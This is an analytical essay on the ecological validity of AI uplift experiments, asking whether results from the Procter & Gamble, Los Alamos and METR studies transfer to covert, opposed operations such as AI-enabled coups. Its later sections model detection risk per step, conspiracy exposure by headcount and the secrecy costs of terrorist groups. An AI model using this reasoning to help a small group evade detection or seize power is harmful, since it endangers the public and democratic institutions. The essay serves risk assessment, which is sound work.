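# Ecological validity of AI uplift experiments under opposition, secrecy and friction

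## What uplift experiments measure and what real operations add

Uplift is the improvement in people's performance on a task that access to an AI system causes. Uplift experiments measure it by comparing people who have the AI with people who do the same task without it. Developers, governments and independent institutes use the results to estimate benefits, such as faster programming, and dangers, such as help for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The results also bear on whether a few people with AI could do what once took a large organization, including seizing power illegitimately.

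Using uplift experiments to judge real operations raises a problem of ecological validity, or how closely an experiment's conditions match those in which its result will be applied. People who try to seize power face opponents, have to hide, need physical supplies and work in changing circumstances. Participants in uplift experiments mostly work undisturbed on a task that doesn't change.

### Two groups and a difference

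Uplift experiments take their design from medicine. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and give both the same task. One group works with the AI and the other, the control group, works without it. The difference between the groups' average results is the estimate of uplift. Assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated, and comparing users with non-users would mix the effects of those qualities with the effect of the tool.

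Every uplift figure is relative to the tools the control group has. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Everyone had the internet, and half also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. Within two attempts, four of the five people with o1 finished the task, compared with three of the five without it. The groups differed by only one person, so the pilot was too small to show how large the uplift is. Even a large version would have measured what o1 adds to the internet, which is a different quantity from what it adds to a library.

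"Uplift" also implies a gain, but some experiments find none. Hong and colleagues' 2026 trial with 153 novices found no significant difference in completing a core set of biology tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025.

When METR tried to repeat that trial, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, as *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains. Those who refuse are probably the people AI helps most, so the remaining sample makes the speed-up look too small. METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had no group without AI. It randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer Anthropic model, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, and gave them all eight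 hours of active work to make the same script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the uplift of one model over another, and it does not show how people without any AI would have done.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

The clearest evidence on whether AI can stand in for a colleague comes from an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes how 776 of the company's professionals spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. (The 2026 journal version lists 791 randomized participants, of whom 776 gave complete data.) The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development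 and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

The researchers express the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations means the average person with AI scores higher than about 64% of people working alone without it.

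| Group | Proposals | Gain in quality over working alone without AI (standard deviations) | Gain in percent | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | – | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.24 | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 10.2% | 15.0% |

The main result is that individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. The individuals scored 0.13 higher, but the reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.11 on that gap, so the data don't establish a difference between the two groups.

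AI added 0.37 for people working alone but only 0.15 for pairs (0.39 minus 0.24), and the researchers could not distinguish that 0.15 from zero. The difference, −0.22, is an interaction effect, meaning the amount by which having a colleague changes the effect of AI. The standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.17 around it, so chance could account for it, even with 550 proposals. If it is real, having a colleague, a single feature of the setting, cut the uplift by more than half, and a test of only lone workers would have missed this.

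Some findings support keeping the second person. Pairs with AI produced proposals in the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI, though the difference was borderline significant. Participants also had to choose the best of five ideas to develop. Pairs without AI chose correctly about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI, but AI improved the ideas enough to outweigh the poorer choices.

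Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that their figures understate the benefit of AI because the participants had little practice with it. The models of 2024 are also far behind those of 2026, which is a stronger reason to treat the figures as dated. However, the work lasted one day and took place online at a single company, and most teammates did not know each other. The judges scored written proposals, and nobody had to manufacture the product, ship it or defend it against a competitor.

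### Why the number of people matters

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue that AI could remove a safeguard against coups. Someone who wants to seize a state has always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse, desert or warn the authorities. If AI systems can do the work of those people, would-be usurpers no longer have to win them over. They describe several ways this could happen. Leaders could staff institutions with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a small group could get sole access to capabilities such as strategic planning and cyber offence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally, also contrasts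 traditional coups, which need many conspirators, with an AI-enabled coup that a small group might carry out.

The Procter & Gamble result gives this argument some support, since it shows AI supplying part of what a knowledgeable colleague contributes. But it falls well short of establishing the conclusion, because going from two people to one is a much smaller step than going from thousands to a handful. The colleague in the experiment contributed ideas, while a soldier at a checkpoint contributes physical presence and a willingness to obey, and an experiment on product proposals does not test whether AI can replace those. The worry about coups depends on AI replacing both labour and consent, and existing uplift experiments test only whether it can replace labour, under easy conditions.

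### Ecological, external and construct validity

Social scientists have separate names for the ways such an inference can fail. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the policy institute RAND, uses three that are standard in the literature on randomized controlled trials (RCTs). Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the difference seen in the experiment. External validity is how well a causal effect holds for other people, settings, times and outcomes. Construct validity is how well what a researcher manipulates and measures matches the ideas behind it, for instance whether a score for a written plan captures the ability to carry the plan out.

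Ecological validity overlaps with external validity, but an experiment can have one without the other. An effect measured in an artificial setting may still hold elsewhere if the missing features make no difference to it, while one measured in a natural setting may not. The Procter & Gamble workshop closely resembled the company's own early product development, so its ecological validity is high for that purpose and low for a clandestine operation.

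The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s, used it more narrowly, to mean the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. In an example from *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*, an observer guesses a stranger's age, and the ecological validity of a visible cue such as grey hair is its correlation with the stranger's true age. The modern meaning is closer to what Brunswik called representative design, which requires researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives the underlying rule that results generalize only to the kinds of circumstances the researcher has sampled.

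*The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) objects that psychologists now call experiments ecologically invalid without naming the conditions that the experiments fail to match. The entry on ecological validity in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, also warns against using the term as a cudgel. The complaint is fair and applies to uplift experiments too. "The real world" includes both a product workshop and a coup, and an experiment that resembles one will not resemble the other. A critic therefore has to name the target operation (the real activity that the result should predict) and say how the experiment differs from it.

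### What the experiments leave out

An attempt to seize power differs from uplift experiments in four main ways. One is opposition. No rival tried to undermine participants' proposals in the Procter & Gamble experiment, and some tests of AI hacking take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, with nobody watching for intruders. Another is secrecy. The Procter & Gamble researchers recorded every prompt and transcribed the teams' conversations, whereas conspirators risk exposure each time they consult anyone.

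The Los Alamos experiment differs most visibly from real operations in its physical logistics. Staff gave participants every reagent and instrument, including ready-to-use DNA, after a technician had checked that the procedure worked with those materials, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues stress the large gap between describing a biological procedure and carrying it out. Conditions stayed fixed in METR's pilot, where participants had one script to speed up and the task was the same from the first hour to the eighth.

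Leaving these factors out does not always distort the measured uplift. If opposition lowers both groups' results by the same amount, the difference between them, which is the uplift, stays the same. The omission matters only when the missing factor changes the effect of AI, as the colleague at Procter & Gamble may have done, and the direction of that change is hard to guess in advance. An active opponent might reduce uplift by exploiting AI's mistakes, or increase it by creating rapidly shifting problems in which fast advice is most useful.

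### What practitioners say about their own experiments

The people who run uplift experiments share many of these doubts. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025, for 30 to 70 minutes each. All had run an uplift experiment or were running one. Two researchers independently read each transcript and marked its themes. The interviews covered 16 experiments, with a median of 110 participants. Six dealt with biology, and seven aimed at least partly to assess misuse by an attacker. The sample has gaps because only one interviewee worked at an AI company, nearly all were in the United States, and ten had worked on a single experiment.

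The team identified nine challenges from the interviews. Two arise in the design: finding a measure that reflects real behaviour, and deciding what the control group may use now that AI is part of ordinary software. Two concern participants, who may differ from the people of interest and who vary in their skill with AI. Three arise while the experiment runs. Developers may change the model partway through, participants in the control group may secretly use AI or pick up methods from the others, and people who know they have AI may perform differently because they expect it to help. The last two arise afterwards, when confidentiality prevents publication of important details and when readers apply a result to later models and more practised users.

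An unrealistic task can still show that one model helps more than another, so an interviewee working on a cybersecurity experiment overstated the point a little in asking, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" But such a task cannot support a forecast about attackers, which is the reason these experiments are funded.

Another problem is that researchers cannot recruit real conspirators or terrorists, so they recruit students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints are different. Even lawful groups can be too expensive to recruit, and one interviewee who wanted to study lawyers settled for law students. For a seizure of power, the mismatch is worse than a difference in skill, because volunteers in a laboratory have nothing to lose and no reason to distrust each other.

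The third worry is that experiments test too few pathways. A malicious actor could pursue a harmful project in many ways, but researchers have to pick one or two to study. An interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on the chosen route does not rule out uplift on the others. A null result may therefore give false comfort, while a large uplift measured without opponents or shortages may cause too much alarm, and one experiment can have both faults. Paskov and colleagues mention that misuse takes place in adversarial settings as one reason why realistic measures are hard to build, but their nine challenges do not include an opponent, and their nine remedies do not include an opposing team.

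## Describing the target operation and calculating what friction does to uplift

To judge whether a measured uplift would hold in a real operation, an analyst has to describe the operation that the result should predict, compare it with the experiment, and calculate how much the features missing from the experiment could change the uplift. Most of these features are sources of friction, the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for the delays, errors, shortages and accidents that make simple things hard. Opponents and the need to hide cause a good deal of it. Friction can reduce uplift, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on which part of the work it affects.

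### The target operation

A usable description of the target operation specifies who acts, who opposes them, what must stay hidden, which parts of the work are physical, how long it lasts and what counts as success. The analyst then marks each item as present in the experiment, simulated or absent. The table does this for the Procter & Gamble and Los Alamos experiments, using a covert, year-long attempt by about five people to seize control of a government as the target.

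| Item | Target operation | Procter & Gamble | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Five people who face prison if they fail | Simulated (employees, alone or in pairs) | Simulated (ten employees new to laboratory work) |
| Who opposes | Police, courts, loyal officials, rivals | Absent | Absent |
| What must stay hidden | The plan and the people in it | Absent | Absent |
| Which parts are physical | Equipment, transport, people on the spot | Absent | Simulated (real bench work, but staff provided all supplies) |
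| How long it lasts | A year | Absent (one day) | Absent (two attempts) |
| What counts as success | Control that opponents cannot reverse | Simulated (judges' scores for a proposal) | Simulated (bacteria that make a harmless protein) |

Neither group of researchers set out to predict a coup, so the gaps are a problem only for people who cite the results for that purpose. The items marked "simulated" need more thought than the absent ones because stand-ins vary in quality. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, researchers who recruit stand-ins for terrorists have to assume which characteristics of terrorists matter most. The standard also recommends that evaluators disclose how they chose and designed the task, as far as security allows.

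The checklist is a specialized version of an older one. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, a review for political scientists, credit it to Cronbach and Shapiro, who in 1982 divided the question of where a result applies into units (the people or groups under study), treatments (what the researchers give them), outcomes (what the researchers measure) and settings (the surroundings). Opponents, secrecy and physical work all belong to settings, the part that uplift experiments neglect most. The six questions don't cover the treatment, which here is AI, so the description should also state which model the operation would use and what its members would use otherwise, since every uplift figure is relative to that alternative.

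Findley and colleagues add time and mechanisms to the list. A mechanism is the route by which the treatment works, and it can differ even when the effect looks the same. AI helped at Procter & Gamble by supplying ideas, whereas the argument about coups depends on AI replacing people who might refuse orders. Findley and colleagues also warn that the dimensions interact. In their example, the result of a survey experiment on aid and social trust in Liberia might hold in a later year, or with a different measure of trust, but fail if both change at once. Similarly, AI uplift might persist when the task is longer, or when there is an opponent, but not when both are true.

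Random assignment doesn't help with any of this. Findley and colleagues describe an experiment's estimate as the true effect in the target plus four errors, and a well-run randomized experiment removes only two of them. The other two come from studying unrepresentative people, places or times, and from using treatments or outcomes that differ from the ones of interest. Researchers rarely discuss either at length. In a sample of more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals, about 65% mentioned external validity in some form, but only a handful gave it a dedicated discussion.

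An easy safeguard is to state the claim in one sentence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has a template that covers the population and task, the AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the study period, and ends with a statement that anything beyond a stated scope needs more evidence. For the Procter & Gamble experiment, the claim would be roughly that, among the company's professionals developing product ideas alone, access to a GPT-4 tool for one day raised the judged quality of proposals by 0.37 standard deviations compared with working alone without it. That claim does not cover conspirators, so an analyst who wants to apply it to them has to add an argument.

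### Carrying a result to a new setting

The theory of such arguments is called transportability. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity* (a different paper from the political scientists' review) define it as a licence to transfer causal effects from an experiment to a new population in which researchers can only observe. Their first example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the solution is to take the effect in each age group and average again, using New York's age distribution. Applied to uplift, the formula is:

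uplift in the target = sum over all groups of (uplift measured in the group × the group's share of the target)

Suppose that AI raises the success rate of novices by 30 percentage points and that of experts by 10. An experiment with equal numbers of each would find an uplift of 20 points. If experts make up 90% of the people in the target operation, the expected uplift there is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30, or 12 points.

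The formula depends on the assumption that people in the same group respond alike in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show that this assumption can easily fail when people are grouped by language skill instead of age. Language skill is correlated with age but has no effect of its own. If New Yorkers' skill levels differ only because they learn the language younger, the difference doesn't predict how they will respond to treatment, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. The same risk arises when researchers group participants by a proxy for ability, such as years of experience.

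Opposition poses a more basic obstacle. Reweighting requires the experiment to include some of every kind of case that matters in the target, a condition that *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) calls positivity of trial participation. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (2022) gives a medical example in which the target consists of people at risk of obesity, none of whom has a body mass index above 35, so results from patients above 35 cannot be reweighted to fit them. Covert operations all face opponents, and none of the participants at Procter & Gamble did, so the formula requires an uplift under opposition that nobody has measured and that adjusting for age, skill or profession cannot supply.

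The weighting is more complicated when the treatment changes the feature that defines the groups. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a drug alters a biological marker, which in turn affects the disease, so the correct weights are the shares of patients at each level of the marker after taking the drug. Detection by opponents is a feature of this kind, since using AI may make a team easier or harder to notice. An analyst therefore needs two detection rates, one with AI and one without, rather than a general rate for such operations.

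More experiments can help only if they take place in different conditions. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) illustrates this with trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). It predicts the effect in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. These give at most five independent comparisons, too few to estimate the influence of nine features of the lending environment, so the effects of at least four combinations of those features remain undetermined. Larger trials would make each country's result more precise but would not add comparisons between countries. By the same count, separating the effects of the six items in the checklist would take at least seven experiments in suitably different conditions, and more if the items interact.

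Boyarsky and colleagues recommend reporting a range under a stated assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one experiment has neither opposition nor secrecy and finds an uplift of 30 points, while another has both and finds 18. Together the two conditions removed 12 points, but the data don't show how much each removed, so the uplift under opposition alone is unknown. If the analyst assumes that the effects add up and that neither condition can change the uplift by more than 10 points, opposition must account for a loss of between 2 and 10 points, which puts the uplift under opposition alone between 20 and 28. They recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and showing how each one narrows the range.

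When no experiment includes the missing condition, *Transportability without positivity* (2023) proposes combining the trial's statistics with a simulation of the part the trial left out. The four calculations below are very simple simulations of this kind. Their inputs are illustrative, not taken from real operations, so the results show how a conclusion depends on an assumption and are not forecasts.

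### Difference or ratio

Suppose that 30% of teams succeed without AI and 60% succeed with it when nobody opposes them, and that opponents reduce these rates to 15% and 30%. Opposition then halves the uplift measured as a difference, from 30 percentage points to 15, but the uplift measured as a ratio is still 2.

Whether opposition changes uplift depends on the scale used to measure it. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives formulas for the interaction effect in a four-group design like this one. On the difference scale, one adds the success rates of the group with both factors (AI and opponents) and the group with neither, then subtracts the rates of the two groups with one factor each. Here that is 30 + 30 − 60 − 15, or −15 points. On the ratio scale, one multiplies instead of adding and divides instead of subtracting, which gives (0.30 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.15) = 1, meaning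 no interaction. One researcher could therefore honestly report that opposition halves the uplift, and another could honestly report from the same data that opposition leaves it unchanged. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, state the general rule that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of the two scales.

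A constant ratio assumes that opponents stop the same share of otherwise successful operations, here half, whether or not the team used AI. Alternatively, in every 100 teams, AI might enable 30 to succeed that would otherwise fail, whatever the opponents do. Opposition would then lower the success rates from 30% without AI and 60% with it to, for example, 15% and 45%. The difference stays at 30 points while the ratio rises from 2 to 3. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives a similar numerical example, in which a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The gain is 5 in both groups, but the ratio is 2 in one and 1.33 in the other.

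Medical statisticians have argued for decades over which measure to prefer. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the difference is generally easier to carry to a new population, because it requires adjustment only for whatever changes the treatment's effect, while a ratio usually requires adjustment for everything that affects the outcome. Ratios do transfer well in special cases. In the paper's example, drugs for high blood pressure multiply the five-year risk of a stroke by 0.6 for patients at both mild and moderate risk, but lower that risk by 0.006 in the mild group and 0.080 in the moderate group. Ratios would also transfer well if opposition worked as a pure filter.

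Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. In the first set of figures, AI doubles the success rate with and without opponents, but it cuts failures by 43% without opponents (from 70% to 40%) and by only 18% with them (from 85% to 70%). Experimenters should therefore publish all four success rates so that readers can compute whatever measure they need. Someone estimating harm will usually need the difference between the success rates with and without AI, because it gives the number of extra successes that AI causes per hundred attempts.

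### The bottleneck

Experiments often time one task, while an operation consists of many, some of which AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces it to a 1967 paper by Amdahl and applies it to teams of people and AI agents.

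Suppose a job takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on planning, writing and analysis. If AI does that part ten times faster, it takes 4 days. The other 60 days, spent on things like deliveries and travel, don't change, so the job takes 64 days and the overall speed-up is about 1.56. An infinitely fast AI would only raise this to 1.67. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in hardware design, gives a starker example: speeding up a fifth of the work twentyfold makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, and even an infinite speed-up of that fifth would make it only 1.25 times faster.

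The formula also shows that f deserves more attention than s. Raising s from 10 to infinity improves the overall speed-up by about 0.1, whereas raising f from 0.4 to 0.6 improves it by about 0.6, to 2.17. Uplift experiments mostly measure s. In METR's pilot, for example, a newer model made one piece of work 1.8 times faster than an older model did. If such work made up 40% of a project, the project would go 1.22 times faster, but the pilot provides no evidence about whether 40% is the right share.

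Friction enters the calculation as extra days, and what matters is where they fall.

| Source of friction | Days without AI | Days with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 40 = 100 | 60 + 4 = 64 | 1.56 |
| Shortages add 60 days of waiting | 120 + 40 = 160 | 120 + 4 = 124 | 1.29 |
| Setbacks add 60 days of replanning | 60 + 100 = 160 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 2.29 |

The shortages and the setbacks each slow the unaided team by 60 days. The shortages reduce uplift because AI cannot make a delivery arrive sooner. The setbacks increase it because they create more of the work that AI does quickly. Anyone who thinks friction must reduce uplift is assuming that it consists mainly of waiting.

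Uplift therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up the response to a surprise. *The Novelty Bottleneck* assumes that novel work stays with people, however many AI agents they have. If so, an inventive opponent who keeps creating unfamiliar problems would reduce uplift. The paper's simulations quantify this assumption but cannot test it, as the paper acknowledges. The opposite assumption, that AI helps most when a plan has just collapsed and people need a new one quickly, also needs testing.

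Checking may be another bottleneck. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that AI has moved the constraint from producing drafts to verifying them, because people review AI's output imperfectly and the errors they miss come back later as rework. It cites a review that found productivity gains of 20–60% in randomized trials and 15–30% in field experiments. The bottleneck formula would predict smaller gains in the field, but the two sets of studies also cover different jobs and workers, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

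The formula treats work as a single sequence of tasks, but *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that a real project's elapsed time depends on the longest chain of dependent tasks, competition for resources and when people are available. Speeding up a task that nobody is waiting for doesn't finish the project sooner. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested a related version of the formula, in which the speed-up comes from adding AI agents. Larger teams sped up less than the formula allows, even when the researchers had divided the work in advance and nearly all of it could run in parallel. The formula's result is therefore better read as an upper limit on the speed-up than as a prediction of elapsed time. The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work, although people with faster tools often attempt more.

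### Detection at each step

In a test with nobody watching, a team can fail only by getting the task wrong, but in a real operation it can also fail because someone notices. Suppose an operation has 32 steps, each with the same independent probability p of detection. The probability of completing all of them undetected is (1 − p)^32, which is 72% when p is 1%, 38% when p is 3%, and 19% when p is 5%. Small differences in the risk per step therefore have a large effect on the operation's chance of success.

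This can wipe out an uplift. Suppose AI raises a team's chance of doing the technical work correctly from 50% to 90% but also makes the team more conspicuous, increasing the risk per step from 1% to 3%. Without defenders, the uplift is 40 percentage points. With defenders, the team succeeds 36% of the time without AI (0.50 × 0.72) and 34% of the time with it (0.90 × 0.38). If the risk per step were 3% with or without AI, defenders would act as the filter described above, reducing the difference between the two success rates but not their ratio.

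Detection can also raise uplift. Suppose AI adds nothing to a team's skill but lets it finish in 16 steps instead of 32. An experiment without defenders would measure zero uplift, because the team succeeds equally often with or without AI. But at a 3% risk of detection per step, the team goes undetected 61% of the time with AI and 38% without it, so AI does improve its chance of success.

The formula assumes that each step carries the same risk regardless of what came before. If defenders instead become more alert, so that the risk is 1% for the first 16 steps and 5% for the last 16, the chance of getting through is 37%, almost the same as with a constant 3%. Variation between operations matters more. If half of all operations face weak defenders (1% per step) and half face strong ones (5%), the average risk is still 3%, but the average chance of getting through is 46%. Using an average risk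 in the formula therefore tends to underestimate how many operations go undetected. The formula also counts any detection as the end of the operation, so if defenders act on only some of their alerts, p should be the probability that they notice and respond.

### Exposure by headcount

Larger conspiracies have more people who can talk, be overheard or change their minds. A simple model gives each member the same monthly probability p of exposing the group, so the chance of staying hidden is (1 − p)^(people × months). If p is 0.5%, a group of 100 has about a 0.2% chance of staying hidden for a year, and a group of 5 has about a 74% chance.

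Combining this with invented figures for the ability to do the work shows why the choice of comparison matters so much.

| Group | Completes the work if nobody is looking | Stays hidden for a year | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people without AI | 60% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 people without AI | 2% | 74% | 1.5% |
| 5 people with AI | 40% | 74% | 30% |

Uplift usually means the difference between the five people with AI and the same five without it. Secrecy, again acting as a filter, shrinks that uplift from 38 points to 28. But the argument about coups depends on comparing the five with the large organization they would replace. The five with AI do 20 points worse than the hundred when secrecy doesn't matter, and 29 points better when it does. An experiment that found a small AI-assisted team somewhat weaker than a big department therefore shouldn't reassure us about covert operations.

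This result assumes that AI substitutes for people without adding exposure of its own, and that members expose the group independently of one another. Both assumptions are doubtful. For instance, an AI company might notice what its customers are doing. If using AI added a 5% risk of exposure each month, the five people's chance of staying hidden would fall from 74% to 40%.

Dropping the independence assumption has a larger effect. Members of one group share recruiters, habits and enemies, so some groups will be much more secure than others. Suppose half of all groups have a monthly risk of 0.1% per person and the other half 0.9%, which keeps the average at 0.5%. Groups of 100 now stay hidden 15% of the time instead of 0.2%, while groups of five go from 74% to 76%. The small group's advantage drops from about 300-fold to about fivefold, so most of its original size came from assuming independence.

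### Where the inputs would come from

Each calculation depends on quantities that some kind of evidence could supply.

| Calculation | Inputs needed | Evidence that would supply them |
|---|---|---|
| Difference or ratio | Success rates with and without AI, with and without opponents | Experiments that randomize both AI access and an opposing team; records of earlier exercises with live opponents |
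| Bottleneck | Share of the work that AI speeds up, and by how much | Timed records of whole projects, including supply and hands-on work |
| Detection at each step | Number of steps, and risk per step with and without AI | Cyber range tests with an active defender |
| Exposure by headcount | Risk per person-month, how much it varies between groups, and any risk that AI adds | Historical cases of leaks; experiments on concealment |

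Comparing uplift across the easier and harder settings of existing studies gives weaker evidence of how difficulty affects uplift than making the setting harder on purpose. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a research network on governance and politics, explains that settings differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The strongest evidence comes from randomly assigning the difficulty of the setting, independently of AI access. Estimating this interaction between difficulty and AI access takes many more participants than estimating uplift alone.

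Even a good estimate of these inputs can go out of date, because opponents react. EGAP gives the example of a cash grant that works in 200 villages but has different effects in 1,000, once the villages left out learn of it and demand something from the government. Defenders who have never faced an AI-assisted team may detect 1% of its steps, but far more after a year of facing such teams. A forecast should therefore include the date of its detection risk estimate and the experience of the defenders it is based on.

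## What secrecy costs a team, and whether AI lowers the cost

The headcount calculation treated exposure as a chance event that could happen to any member in any month. But hiding also changes how a group works. Members write less down, check on each other less and consult fewer people, and their work suffers. The performance a team gives up to stay undetected is its secrecy cost.

If AI reduces the performance a team loses to secrecy, then secrecy increases AI uplift by the same amount. Suppose, with invented scores, that teams without AI average 50 on a task when they work openly and 30 when they have to hide, while teams with AI average 70 and 60. Secrecy lowers the average by 20 points without AI and by 10 with it, and AI raises the average by 20 points in the open and by 30 in hiding. Both differences are 10 points because they come from the same four scores. So if AI does reduce the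 loss from secrecy, experiments without secrecy understate uplift for teams that have to hide, and if AI increases the loss, they overstate it.

### Why covert groups work badly

*The Terrorist's Dilemma*, by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro (reviewed in Marone 2014), treats terrorist groups as ordinary organizations whose leaders delegate work to people with priorities of their own. A company handles that problem by supervising its staff, but a covert group that does so creates messages and records that could expose it. Its leaders therefore have to trade security against both using money efficiently and controlling whom the group attacks.

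An earlier chapter by Shapiro, *Terrorist Organizations' Vulnerabilities and Inefficiencies*, traces the waste to people who raise and move money, who run smaller risks than those who carry out attacks. In a sample of 366 participants in al Qaeda and related groups, about 40% of captured local leaders received a life or death sentence, compared with 8% of support staff. The safer jobs attract less committed people, some of whom keep part of the money. Leaders can audit them, pay by results, punish theft or require members to vouch for one another, but each remedy adds messages, grievances or connections that make the group easier to expose. In 1999 the al Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri emailed a cell in Yemen to complain that its accounts had no dates and that salaries had taken 45% of the $22,301 it had received.

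The book draws on 108 memoirs from 40 groups, captured records of al Qaeda in Iraq, and comparisons of groups within the same conflict. Shapiro argues that memoir writers tend to play down internal quarrels, so any bias in the memoirs should weaken the evidence for his theory. The Iraqi records are a fairer test because they became available only after he had developed the theory, although they are not a random sample.

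The Provisional IRA doesn't fit the expected tradeoff between security and efficiency well, because its reorganization between 1976 and 1979 made it both more secure and more efficient without much loss of control. Shapiro attributes this to new organizational technology and says such innovations are rare in terrorism. Marone questions what counts as organizational technology and whether it really is rare. AI could plausibly be such a technology, and if it is, the drawbacks of secrecy observed in older groups would be a poor guide to those in groups that use AI.

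Studies of other conspiracies also find that concealment shapes how people work together. Morselli, Giguère and Petit compared a drug-importing ring with the network behind the attacks of September 11, 2001, in a 2007 article. The ring needed regular income and organized itself for speed, while the attackers could wait and gave up more efficiency for security. In a 1993 study, Baker and Faulkner reconstructed who communicated with whom in three price-fixing conspiracies among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. The conspiracies differed in how much information their members had to exchange. Baker and Faulkner concluded that the need for concealment shaped these networks more than the need for efficiency did, although the information requirements mattered too.

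*The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) uses a mathematical model to score possible patterns of contact within a group for secrecy and for efficient communication, then applies bargaining theory to find a balance between the two. The paper repeats the analysis for several scenarios because the best balance depends on how exposure happens and how much information the members need to share.

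This literature doesn't give uplift analysts a number for the effect of secrecy, such as the share of performance a team loses on a given task by hiding. The groups studied differ in goals, size and enemies, and most of them were caught. But the studies consistently show that secrecy makes supervision and communication harder. An AI system that needs less supervision than a person, or that answers questions a team would otherwise have to take to outsiders, could plausibly reduce these difficulties.

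### How often conspirators talk

The other quantity an analyst needs is the risk that a member gives the group away. The best-known estimate comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which set out to show that a hoax as large as a faked moon landing could not have stayed secret. The model assumes that any leak from inside is enough to expose the conspiracy and that leaks are independent of one another. For a group of constant size,

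chance of exposure within t years = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people in the conspiracy, p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, and φ is the yearly rate of leaks from the whole group.

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic tests. Grimes assumed that each scandal's chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it came out, and solved for p.

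| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

At the lowest of these rates, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) gives several reasons to distrust Grimes's estimates. All three cases came to light, and nobody can count the conspiracies that never did, so the sample probably overstates how likely people are to leak. The headcounts have the opposite effect. Grimes deliberately counted the NSA's entire staff, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt, though most of them presumably knew nothing about PRISM. Dividing the leaks among too many people understates how likely each person is to leak. The Tuskegee researchers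 published their work in medical journals throughout, so those 25 years don't measure how long anyone kept a secret.

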